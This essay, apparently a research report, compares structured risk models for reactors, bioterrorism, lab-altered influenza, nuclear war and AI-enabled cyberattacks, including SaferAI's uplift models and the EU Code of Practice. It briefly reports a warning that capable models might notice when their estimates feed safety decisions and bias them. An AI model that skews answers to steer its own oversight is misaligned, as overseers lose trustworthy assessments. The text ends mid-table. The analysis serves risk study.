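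Part of the failure was in how the case was written. BAE Systems left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The company that was supposed to provide an independent check approved the case without proper scrutiny. The ministry then closed the remaining hazards on weak grounds. Anyone who checked the hazard list would have seen how much was unfinished, but each organisation relied on the previous one's assurance.

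Haddon-Cave found a deeper cause in an assumption, shared on all sides, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. People set out to document a conclusion they already held. An analyst can do that with a fault tree as easily as with an essay, and General Electric's figure of 1 in 400 trillion suggests that some did. The Nimrod did have a long operating record, unlike early reactors. But engineers had added the duct's extra branch and the equipment for refuelling in the air after the aircraft entered service, so many of its safe years came before those changes.

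## Case reports where there was almost no record to learn from

Reactors, spacecraft and aircraft ran long enough to have accidents, which tested engineers' predictions. People assessing a new technology rarely have such a record. Governments have also had to assess the risks of bioterrorism, accidents with altered influenza viruses, and nuclear war with almost no record to learn from. There are too few events to show whose estimates were right, but we can still ask whether a structured model made the experts' disagreement clearer than prose would have, and whether it led to better decisions.

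### The bioterrorism event trees

In 2004 a US presidential directive required regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the first in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The Council published its review in 2008 as *A Call for Change*.

The department had borrowed the method from reactor safety. In slides that DHS (2008) later attached to its reply, the contractor Battelle told the reviewers that moving event trees from reactor accidents to terrorism was "in general straightforward".

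For each of 28 biological agents, the analysts drew an event tree with 17 stages, starting with how often a group would attempt an attack and including the choice of target and the authorities' chances to intervene. Experts gave a probability for every outcome at each stage, taking account of some of the earlier stages. A computer multiplied together the probabilities along each path and the deaths expected at its end. The sum across all paths was the agent's expected deaths, and the department ranked the agents by that figure.

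*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review of the model, reports that one agent's tree could in theory have 350 million paths, built from 5,448 separate probabilities. Many paths ended early, and the largest actual tree had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 50,000, it would add 0.000005 expected deaths to the total. Nobody could check such a figure against events. The reviewers also found that the disease-spread model needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list.

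### What the reviewers found in the arithmetic

The model allowed for a group that attacks repeatedly until the authorities stop it. If a group has carried out one attack and has a 0.9 chance each time of succeeding again, the expected number of attacks is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. The department's formula gave 1.25. The reviewers spotted the error by asking what happens if the group can never be stopped. The expected number should then be infinite, but the formula still gave 1.25. After the reviewers objected, the contractor offered a new formula, which gave 91 for the 0.9 chance.

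Their deeper objection to this part of the model was that the government would change its defences after a real attack, as it did after September 2001, and every probability in the tree would then be out of date.

The department also divided all its results by an undisclosed constant, so that the expected deaths for the 28 agents added up to 1. With only two agents, expected deaths of 30 and 10 would appear as 0.75 and 0.25. If a better alarm system cut both by two-thirds, the reported figures would not change, and an official who had paid for the alarms would see no benefit. The reviewers could not recover the original figures or reproduce any result.

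Experts had to give a whole distribution for each probability, but the reviewers proved that only the distribution's average affected the final answer. For a chain of such judgments, this holds only if the errors at different stages are independent.

DHS (2008) replied that the reviewers had misunderstood the calculations and that only one of the alleged errors was real. It said it had already corrected that error, which had not affected the results. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the results are classified. But somebody could at least check the formulas, whereas no reviewer could have found a tenfold mistake in a statement like "repeated attacks are a serious concern".

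### Fixed probabilities and an opponent who adapts

Unlike a valve that fails, a terrorist chooses a target and can change it after seeing how it is defended. The department's experts had assigned fixed probabilities to such choices, so the estimated probability that a terrorist would choose an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that the agent was much more dangerous than they had thought. The National Research Council called this a fundamental problem and argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

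For example, a government might have two sites to protect, with experts estimating an 80 percent chance that terrorists attack site A and a 20 percent chance that they attack site B. It can afford either heavy protection for A or light protection for both.

| Defence | Deaths if A is attacked | Deaths if B is attacked | Expected deaths, fixed probabilities | Deaths if the attacker picks the worse site |
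|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 92 | 100 |
| Protect A only | 20 | 60 | 28 | 60 |
| Protect both a little | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With fixed probabilities, protecting A alone looks far better than protecting both sites. If the attacker sees the new defences and moves to B, protecting both is better. Fixed probabilities therefore rank the options in the wrong order in this case, although defenders of reactor models often say that their comparisons between designs are sound even when the totals are wrong.

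In another chapter, the National Academies' review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, offered several alternatives to use alongside event trees. The simplest kept most of the department's tree but made the attacker choose the most damaging option at each of the attacker's stages. A second added the defender's spending. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. A computer searches for the investment that leads to the smallest loss, as in the last column of the table, which covers two sites. The reviewers also proposed a game-theory model.

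The reviewers also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It is relatively cheap and can show officials what they have overlooked about their opponents, but it doesn't by itself show how to divide a budget. It is the closest of the reviewers' suggestions to expert narrative, and they wanted it used to check the scenarios the model ranked highest.

The reviewers acknowledged that planning for the worst attack is conservative. DHS called it unrealistic because, after a decade of modelling, its own scientists could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A terrorist group was therefore unlikely to know which early choices would cause the most deaths. A model of the attacker's choices would need data on the consequences the attacker expected, and nobody had that data.

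In the example, this argument depends only on q, the chance that the attackers notice the protection at A and switch to B. Protecting A alone leads to 28 + 32q expected deaths, compared with 50 for protecting both sites, so the two are equal when q is about 0.69. An official who thinks q is lower than that should protect only A, and one who thinks it is higher should spread the money. Neither side in the real dispute calculated a threshold like this, though their models would have allowed it.

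### The defence of probabilities for terrorism

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts, wrote a defence of event trees that DHS sent to the National Academies in May 2008. They argued that every probability depends on current knowledge and circumstances, so experts can estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences and estimate it again when the defences change. Ranking attacks requires only relative judgments. Experts may not know the chance of a radiological attack in the next ten years, but many would agree that such an attack is more likely than one with a nuclear device because it is easier to carry out.

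In the example, re-estimating solves the problem if the experts correctly foresee the switch. But they have to judge the attacker's response to every plan the government might consider. Ten optional defences make 1,024 possible plans, and each needs its own set of probabilities. The reviewers' models calculate the attacker's response to each plan, but they rely on an assumption about what the attacker wants and knows.

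Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed with them that event trees are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods without giving up probabilities. The poll only weakly supports the 2006 assessment, because the seven may not have known it and were commenting on event trees in general. Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues repeated the case in a 2010 journal article. They argued that intelligence agencies, which watch terrorists continually, are among the best available sources on how terrorists behave.

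Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed this. Their main point is that even perfectly calibrated experts can misjudge a risk when the attacker knows more than they do. Suppose one of ten warehouses has a broken alarm, and the analysts don't know which. They put the chance that a burglar gets in at 1 in 10, which is right for a burglar who picks a warehouse at random. But a burglar who watches the buildings for a week finds the broken alarm and gets in nearly every time. The analysts' estimate is then too low by a factor of nearly ten, although nothing they believed about the warehouses was false. Brown and Cox conclude that asking intelligence analysts to allow for a terrorist's knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorist knows things that the analysts don't.

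They would rather look for decisions that hold up under many different assumptions about the attacker. Protecting both sites in the table is one, because it leads to 50 deaths whatever the attacker does. However, it looks worse than protecting A if the experts' probabilities are right. Gerald Brown had also served on the review committee, so this is more a fuller statement of the first opinion than an independent second one.

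### Whether the ranking helped anyone

The National Research Council told the government not to use the assessment for decisions until it had fixed the faults. The department protested that the committee's interim report had found the method adequate but incomplete. It also said that its simpler, parallel scoring of the agents on several criteria had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. That is some reassurance about the ranking, unless both methods used the same experts and data. It also suggests that the department could have produced most of the ranking without 17 stages and thousands of probabilities.

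There is little evidence that the model led to better decisions. In the National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, the reviewers said they did not know how the agencies would use the results. After the final report came out, DHS promised to adopt all the "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which left it to decide which ones qualified. The published exchange identifies no vaccine, alarm or budget line that changed because of the model. The model did make the disagreement precise, which came down to whether attackers observe defences, what they want, and whether analysts can quantify either.

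### Accidents with altered influenza viruses

Some scientists alter influenza viruses to learn how they might begin spreading between mammals. Critics fear that an infected worker could carry such a virus out of the laboratory and start a pandemic. No such accident is known, so both sides estimated how likely one was by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used two sets of past laboratory records to estimate the chance that a worker becomes infected. They multiplied each estimate by the chance that one infection leads to a pandemic.

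| Infection records | Chance of an infection | Chance that it starts a pandemic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US high-containment laboratories, per laboratory per year | 0.2% | 5–60% | 0.01–0.1% |
| One US research institute, per full-time worker per year | 1% | 5–60% | 0.05–0.6% |

At the first rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the probability of a pandemic by the possible deaths and got an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

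The low end of that range does not follow from the figures quoted in the debate, which put the deaths from a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. A 0.01 percent chance of 2 million deaths gives an expected toll of 200, and an expected toll of 2,000 would need 20 million deaths. Even with 20 million as the low end, the possible deaths span a factor of 70 and the chance of a pandemic only a factor of about 10, so most of the uncertainty in the expected toll comes from how deadly the virus would be.

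Ron Fouchier, who led one of the disputed experiments, heard these estimates at a symposium in December 2014 and said he preferred "no numbers" to "ridiculous numbers that make no sense". A month later he published *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), which multiplied the same kinds of factors and estimated a risk many orders of magnitude lower.

Both sides began with the same US government reports of laboratory incidents from 2004 to 2010. Fouchier conceded that the reports had limitations but thought they probably reflected current safety practice. The choice of records can't explain the gap between the two sides' estimates, because switching from one set to the other changed Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate only five- or sixfold. They had estimated the risk at a typical high-containment laboratory, while Fouchier based his argument on the safeguards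 at his own, where trained, vaccinated staff worked in pairs inside sealed equipment.

Four safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would lower a yearly chance of infection from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, but only if they fail independently. If one badly managed team were responsible for all four, most of that reduction could be lost. Similarly, General Electric got a low figure by multiplying the failure rates of three reactor subsystems, and a shared cause of failure would have made that figure too low.

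Lipsitch and Inglesby's (2015) *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* was published on the same day as Fouchier's article. It is largely about how to interpret the absence of accidental viral infections in the US reports for those years. If no infections occur in N laboratory-years, the true yearly rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3/N, because at 3/N there is still a 5 percent chance of seeing none, which is a conventional cut-off. A clean record of 1,000 laboratory-years therefore rules out a rate well above 0.3 percent but can't distinguish 0.3 percent from 1 in 10 million.

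They also pointed to accidental infections at high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and said that laboratories around the world usually under-report infections. Both points raise the estimate, but neither is enough to work out by how much. These accidents may reflect worse practice than Fouchier's, or they may equally have happened in laboratories whose directors were just as confident as he was.

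This exchange is the section's best case for structured models. The chains of factors turned the dispute into questions that somebody could investigate: how often workers become infected, whether safeguards fail together, and how much credit one laboratory deserves over the average. Better reporting of infections would have reduced the uncertainty about the first question within a few years. If the two sides had instead written essays calling the research reckless or safe, readers would have had to choose between them by reputation.

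It is harder to show that the estimates improved a decision. The US government had already paused funding for such experiments when Lipsitch and Inglesby's article came out, so their figures did not cause the pause, although they could inform the review that followed. Critics of the research had asked for a rigorous and impartial assessment of risks and benefits, but said they expected it to find the risks unjustifiable. Fouchier was defending his own experiments. The range of estimates was so wide that each side could choose inputs that gave the answer it already believed.

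Even with a precise estimate of accident risk, officials would also have needed an estimate of the benefits, and the record for those was no better. One hoped-for benefit was early warning of dangerous strains in nature. One objection, published in Scientific American, was that methods for predicting pandemic risk were largely untested and had never identified a strain as risky before it caused a pandemic.

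### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies committee report requested by the US Department of Defense, reviews the literature on how analysts assess these risks and weighs the strengths and weaknesses of the different approaches. It also examines some of the public assumptions behind US security strategy, which matter here because a strategy can rest on a judgment of risk that nobody has written down as one.

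A base rate gives little help because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, 81 years without an event are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 3.7 percent, or about 31 percent over a decade, but also with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The National Academies also point out that the threats have changed with the geopolitical landscape and with the leadership, capabilities and objectives of US adversaries. A year without nuclear use in the 1990s is therefore poor evidence about a crisis between different leaders with different weapons.

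A model can use related events that did happen. An analyst might estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war by multiplying the number of serious crises a year by the chance that a crisis escalates. Suppose there have been 20 such crises in 80 years, or one every four years. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of escalating, the yearly risk is 0.25 percent. Historians can count the crises, though they will argue about what qualifies. The escalation chance is harder to estimate because no crisis has led to nuclear war, and 20 crises without one are compatible with a chance of up to about 14 percent. At 14 percent, the yearly risk would be about 3.5 percent, close to the upper limit from counting years without nuclear war.

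Breaking the question into steps has hardly narrowed the range, and an analyst who wants a narrower one has to rely on judgment about a single step. The expert now has a more specific question to answer, about leaders under pressure in a crisis, and can draw on what historians know of past crises. Two experts who give very different answers for nuclear war as a whole may also find that they agree about crises and disagree only about escalation. The influenza chain helped in the same way. Breaking the question down does not make either expert's answer about escalation more accurate.

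Both earlier problems return in the nuclear case. Leaders respond to each other's preparations, so a fixed escalation probability has the same fault that the reviewers found in the bioterrorism trees. A leader who believes that a new defence will work may also take more risks in a crisis. For nuclear terrorism, analysts must again judge what an attacker wants and what they can find out. Ezell and von Winterfeldt, who defended event trees for terrorism, accepted that analysts need several methods at once. They quoted the engineer Yacov Haimes's view that no single model can meet every challenge of tracking terrorists.

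Outsiders can't judge whether the study improved any decision. Its second phase examined how the assumptions and methods of risk analysis may affect US strategy, which is close to the question of whether they improved anyone's decisions. The National Academies planned a classified report on that phase with an unclassified summary. The published version, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), is an expanded abridgement of a document with restricted circulation. Only people allowed to read a structured model can examine its reasoning, and in security work that group may be small and may already share the same assumptions.

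## Quantitative risk models for AI and the EU Code of Practice

The most advanced general-purpose AI models can write, program and plan across many subjects, but companies have sold them for only a few years. As with bioterrorism and altered influenza viruses, assessors have to judge catastrophic risks with almost no past catastrophes to learn from. In the European Union, developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to modelling and estimating these risks.

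### What the Code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most capable models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Each company has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company works through the following measures.

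| Measure | What the company must do | What it may choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Develop scenarios in which the risk leads to harm | How many scenarios and how much detail, within what is "appropriate" |
| 3.3 | Model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, building on the scenarios | The method |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm | Numbers, words or a mixture |
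| 4.1 | Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | The criteria and the size of the margin |

The chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This excludes outdated methods but doesn't specify which current one to use. The glossary is more specific about risk modelling, which it defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialise. An expert's overall verdict would therefore not satisfy Measure 3.3, but a company could describe the pathways entirely in words. Under Measure 3.4 it could then report the result as "moderate", as a cell in a risk matrix, or as a range of percentages and a range of euros. The Code therefore requires companies to break a risk into explicit parts, but not to quantify it. It would also accept the kind of matrix that Cox showed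 can rank hazards in the wrong order.

The safety margin in Measure 4.1 must account for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose a company will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and estimates the actual risk at 1 in 5,000. If similar assessments have typically been wrong by a factor of ten, that fivefold gap is too small. But nobody has a record of how accurate past estimates of catastrophic AI risk were, and the Code leaves open which other assessments count as similar. A company that counted the Halden teams' widely scattered predictions of operators' errors as similar would need a very wide margin.

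The estimate may also matter less than it seems, because a company can comply without stating how much expected harm is too much. Companies normally have to express their limits as tiers of model capability, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. They must consider risk estimates when they decide whether to go ahead, but they can choose whether to add them to the tiers.

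Companies describe their modelling, assumptions and estimates in a report to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The Office can therefore examine the reasoning in a way that outside critics of the US bioterrorism model could not, provided it has staff who can follow the calculations.

### How SaferAI built its cyber models

In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most detailed public attempt to put numbers on such pathways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each of which calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars. The models are meant to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that comes from using AI. Capability tests alone measure what a system can do but do not show how much harm would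 follow.

The team began by combining types of attacker, target and method. Attackers ranged from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. With four cybersecurity experts, the team narrowed the combinations to nine scenarios:

- phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs
- data theft with bought passwords
- the theft and sale of login details
- attacks that flood a website with traffic
- ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, against small firms
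- ransomware against large firms
- sabotage of small infrastructure sites
- sabotage of large infrastructure sites
- espionage by a state

The team favoured attacks that were already common and kept only those where it expected AI to help. The nine models therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI makes no difference.

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. A tactic counted as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimated the chance of completing each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, so multiplying these chances doesn't require the steps to be independent.

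Murray and colleagues considered drawing a full attack tree, which is a fault tree for a break-in, but decided against it because company networks differ too much for one tree to represent them, the data are too sparse, and the experts would have had to supply too many numbers. The simpler design makes each question harder to answer. An attacker may have to move from one machine to another several times, and the expert has to estimate one probability that covers all those moves.

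The team then estimated a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They took figures from crime statistics, government agencies, security companies and past cases, and had one specialist review each model. Data on how often attacks fail is rare because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The reviewers also saw finished numbers, which may have biased their judgments towards those figures.

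The team used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to connect the models to the measured abilities of AI systems. It considered 24 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. The team used the hardest task an AI system can complete as the measure of its ability. Neither benchmark tests whether a system can write a deceptive email, although the phishing model depends on that.

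Experts then translated benchmark results into uplift. They estimated how likely a given attacker was to complete a given step against a given target, using an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, but it had ten factors with five levels of AI ability for each, so each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters and gave a second round of estimates.

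The exercise covered one scenario, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that rate, all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, which is little for a large AI company. Finding experts who know both AI and cybersecurity is harder than finding the money, and the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios.

In the final step, a computer fitted a curve to each expert's range, drew a random value for each factor and multiplied the values together. It repeated this many times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the yearly loss.

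### The calculation on a small scale

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million

The 5 percent could be the product of three steps with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. If AI raised these to 0.57, 0.46 and 0.29, an attack would succeed 7.6 percent of the time, about a 50 percent increase, even though no step's chance rose by more than a sixth.

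Now suppose that AI multiplies all four factors by 1.5:

$10 million × 1.5⁴ ≈ $51 million

A modest change in each factor has raised the total fivefold. Multiplying the factors also increases the uncertainty. If experts think the uplift on each factor could be anything from 1 (no effect) to 2.25, the yearly loss could be anywhere from $10 million, the same as without AI, to $256 million, more than 25 times as much.

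Either end of the range requires all four estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and the uncertainty is even on a logarithmic scale, a range with the same confidence level runs from about $22 million to $114 million.

Murray and colleagues partly allow for shared errors by drawing all the factors in one run from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI has no effect on any factor and another thinks it doubles all four. Drawing by expert gives either $10 million or $160 million, with an average of $85 million. Drawing each factor from a randomly chosen expert gives an average of only $51 million, because most draws mix one expert's pessimism with the other's optimism. Drawing by expert keeps each expert's estimates together, but it can't correct an error that all the experts share.

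### What the nine models found

The simulations used two levels of AI ability. The first, already out of date, matched the best systems of October 2025, which could solve 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5 percent of those in BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

At the first level, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. They were higher still at the second level. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. No single one of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

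The team measured these contributions on a logarithmic scale. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, a third of the uplift comes from the extra attackers and two-thirds from their higher success rate, because quadrupling is two doublings. A defender can use this breakdown to decide where to spend. In the small-firm scenario, for attackers without AI, gaining higher privileges on a computer was a bigger obstacle than moving across the network. With the AI systems of late 2025, the order reversed.

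Expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' reasoning was that unreliable AI tools could slow down a skilled attacker. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the method. Their formula for the average of a range gives weight to its ends:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $100,000 but could range from $50,000 to $1 million, with an average of about $242,000. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $110,000, with a range of $80,000 to $150,000. The average drops to about $112,000. The expert thought AI made attacks worse, but the average fell by more than half because the new range left out the rare, very costly attacks. Anyone who saw only the total would draw the wrong conclusion. The team found the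 problem because it could look at the parts of the model.

The nine human experts varied widely in how they handled uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has a reason to give a wider range. The team measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the correlations ranged from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline they had been shown, apparently because they overlooked it. The team weighted all nine equally, whereas Cooke's method would have weighted them by how well they answered test questions.

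Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the numbers directly for decisions. They think the models are more useful for ranking priorities. Engineers defend PRA in the same way, but uneven errors weaken the defence in both cases. Here, the narrowed ranges distorted some scenarios more than others.

### Language models in place of experts

The team used a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill in the scenarios that human experts had not covered. They gave it five invented personas with different cybersecurity backgrounds and asked each for the same estimates. One human expert then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones.

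The small-firm ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between the simulated experts and the nine people. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its inputs. For example, a simulated expert that gives the same chance of success as the humans but half their figures for attackers, attempts and damage produces one-eighth of their total. In the study, the gap in estimated uplift could exceed a factor of ten.

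The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did, and their uncertainty did not grow as the people's did when AI improved. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a system that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told in the prompt that it could also solve all the easier ones. Eight of the nine models rely on these estimators, so the models' totals may be too low, and the narrow ranges probably make them look more precise than they are.

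The match on probabilities is encouraging, but nobody has scored the estimates of the nine people used for comparison. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, from a meeting of 22 experts, reviews other evidence. Capstick and colleagues found that LLMs could supply useful starting assumptions for statistical models, but they tested this on well-defined tasks such as clinical classification. Selby and colleagues found that LLM estimates varied from one LLM to another and were biased towards situations well represented in the training data. That bias is a concern for new kinds of cyberattack, which are by definition poorly represented in the data.

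Using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might detect when an estimate will feed into a safety decision, and that their answers might become systematically biased. They don't recommend excluding LLMs, because there are too few human experts to estimate thousands of parameters. A reasonable compromise is to have a human panel answer a sample of the questions, then use the gap between its answers and the LLMs' to adjust the remaining LLM estimates. SaferAI's comparison would already supply such an adjustment for one scenario, though there is no evidence that the gap would be the same for espionage as for ransomware.

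### Fixed defences and missing feedback

The models assume that defenders do nothing new as AI improves, because the team thinks attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. The models also treat the four main factors as independent at a given level of AI ability. Both assumptions affect the yearly loss of $51 million with AI in the invented case.

Each attack in that case earned criminals more, because the chance of success and the damage had both risen by half. If that attracted new groups, so that their number was multiplied by 2.25 instead of 1.5, the loss would be $76 million. If instead victims saw more attacks succeed and improved their defences until the success rate fell back to 5 percent, the loss would be $34 million. The analyst has to decide which response is stronger, and a formula with four fixed factors leaves that decision out.

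Modelling such links is possible but takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and someone has to estimate each correlation. They think AI capabilities are probably correlated across the steps of an attack, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is also likely to be good at hiding it. Making all the inputs depend on the same two benchmark scores captures some of this correlation.

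Comparing the models with real attacks would show how much these simplifications matter. SaferAI said in 2026 that it had not yet checked its models against incident data but planned to. Three SaferAI team members also worked on the workshop paper, which in September 2026 still listed validation among the least developed parts of the field.

Three obstacles make it hard to check these models against real attacks. Sources disagree about how much damage attacks cause. Incident records rarely note whether the attacker used AI. And as AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, there will be no attacks without AI left to serve as a baseline. Some checks are still feasible now. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing parts of a model with randomised trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with or without AI. Such a trial could show that an expert's figure for one step is badly wrong, but it wouldn't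 measure how many criminals would attempt the attack.

### Whether to ask the experts for the total

In 2026, a critic and a member of the SaferAI team debated online whether estimates built from experts' answers to many narrow questions would be more accurate than estimates from a single direct question. For the direct question, the same experts would see an AI system, be told what it can do, and estimate how much damage it will cause in a year. The critic expected this to produce better estimates, especially when the experts knew more about the system than two benchmark scores.

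The SaferAI member replied that experts in the workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited an elicitation textbook that lists three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of breaking questions up. The member conceded that the studies are old and that any gain from narrow questions could be lost when the model recombines the answers. The experts' preference is weak evidence, because a question can feel easier without the answer being more accurate.

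The critic also objected to treating agreement on the parts as an advantage. Two experts might agree on the number of groups, the attempts, the success rate and the damage, while only one of them expects governments to intervene if losses climb. They would give the same survey answers, so the model would compute the same total for both, even though they disagree about it. The uncertainty has moved into a formula that the organisers chose and that many of the experts might reject. The SaferAI member answered that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, so their disagreement tells us little, whereas narrow questions at least ensure that everyone estimates the same thing. The member granted that averaging over different interpretations might be useful in itself, and that the team had not tested this.

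They came closest to agreeing on what the model leaves out. The critic listed factors that could each change the total substantially, including attackers drawn in by profit, easy targets running out, emergency action by governments, attacks that only AI makes possible, and defenders using AI to find their own flaws first. An expert estimating the total directly can account for all of them, if only roughly. The SaferAI member accepted that the fixed structure was probably the models' biggest drawback, but doubted that experts would handle these effects any better in their heads.

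Suppose a risk model multiplies four factors, each typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the model is more accurate than a direct estimate only when the direct estimate is typically off by more than a factor of 4. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, that threshold rises to about 9. Nobody has measured how good direct estimates of AI-related losses are. The model also depends on experts knowing the individual factors better than the overall risk. That may be true of the chance of breaking into a small firm's network, but it is less likely for the number of criminals who will take up hacking because of an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

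Formulas have outperformed clinicians, but this does not settle the dispute either, because SaferAI's team chose its formula by reasoning about how attacks work and did not fit it to known outcomes.

A cheap test would have two groups of experts forecast next year's losses from ransomware against small firms, one by estimating the total directly and the other by estimating the factors behind it. The organisers could score both forecasts when the figures came in. The SaferAI member said that the team hoped to use both approaches, with the direct estimates used to calibrate the detailed ones, but had lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

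Both the critic and the SaferAI member wanted more than an accurate total. The critic supported asking experts to explain their totals, with explicit models where these helped, so that auditors could check the reasoning. The SaferAI member wanted to know where the risk comes from as well as how large it is, since a defender can't tell from a total alone what to fix. They disagreed about whether the final estimate should come from the formula or from an expert who has seen the formula's result.

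### Two other proposals

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) starts from the limits that AI companies set for themselves. Microsoft's limit, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, which two assessors could easily read differently. The paper proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a system crosses a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading into it, and all the probabilities can be updated when new evidence arrives.

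A small network for phishing shows how. Suppose assessors give a 0.3 chance that an AI system greatly improves phishing emails. If it does, they think there is a 0.5 chance that yearly losses will pass an agreed limit, and if it doesn't, a 0.1 chance:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

Testers then use the system to write emails, and the emails fool most of the volunteers. The assessors think this result had a 0.8 chance of occurring if the system greatly improves phishing and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a great improvement rises from 0.3 to 0.63, which raises the chance of passing the limit from 0.22 to 0.35. A regulator that had promised to order an audit if the chance of passing the limit reached 0.3 would now order one.

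SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks in form, but they follow one attack from step to step. The network in the January proposal represents the wider system, and assessors can include defences such as better email filters as separate causes. This addresses one of the main gaps in SaferAI's models. However, a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The number of probabilities needed also doubles with each yes-or-no cause added, from 8 for an item with three causes to 256 for one with eight, and most of them would have to come from experts.

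The PRA for AI framework, published by Wisakanto and colleagues in 2025, aims to find risks that nobody has thought of, which neither of the approaches above is designed to do. According to Jackson and colleagues, it replaces a list of chosen scenarios with a four-part taxonomy of AI systems, covering their capabilities, their knowledge of particular fields, their tools and access, and the areas of life they could affect. Assessors ask how each item could lead to harm, including harm from incompetence, such as an AI system running a power grid badly. They trace pathways forward from the system and backward from the harm, then place each risk in a band of severity and likelihood and record their assumptions.

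| | SaferAI's models | Bayesian network for thresholds | PRA for AI |
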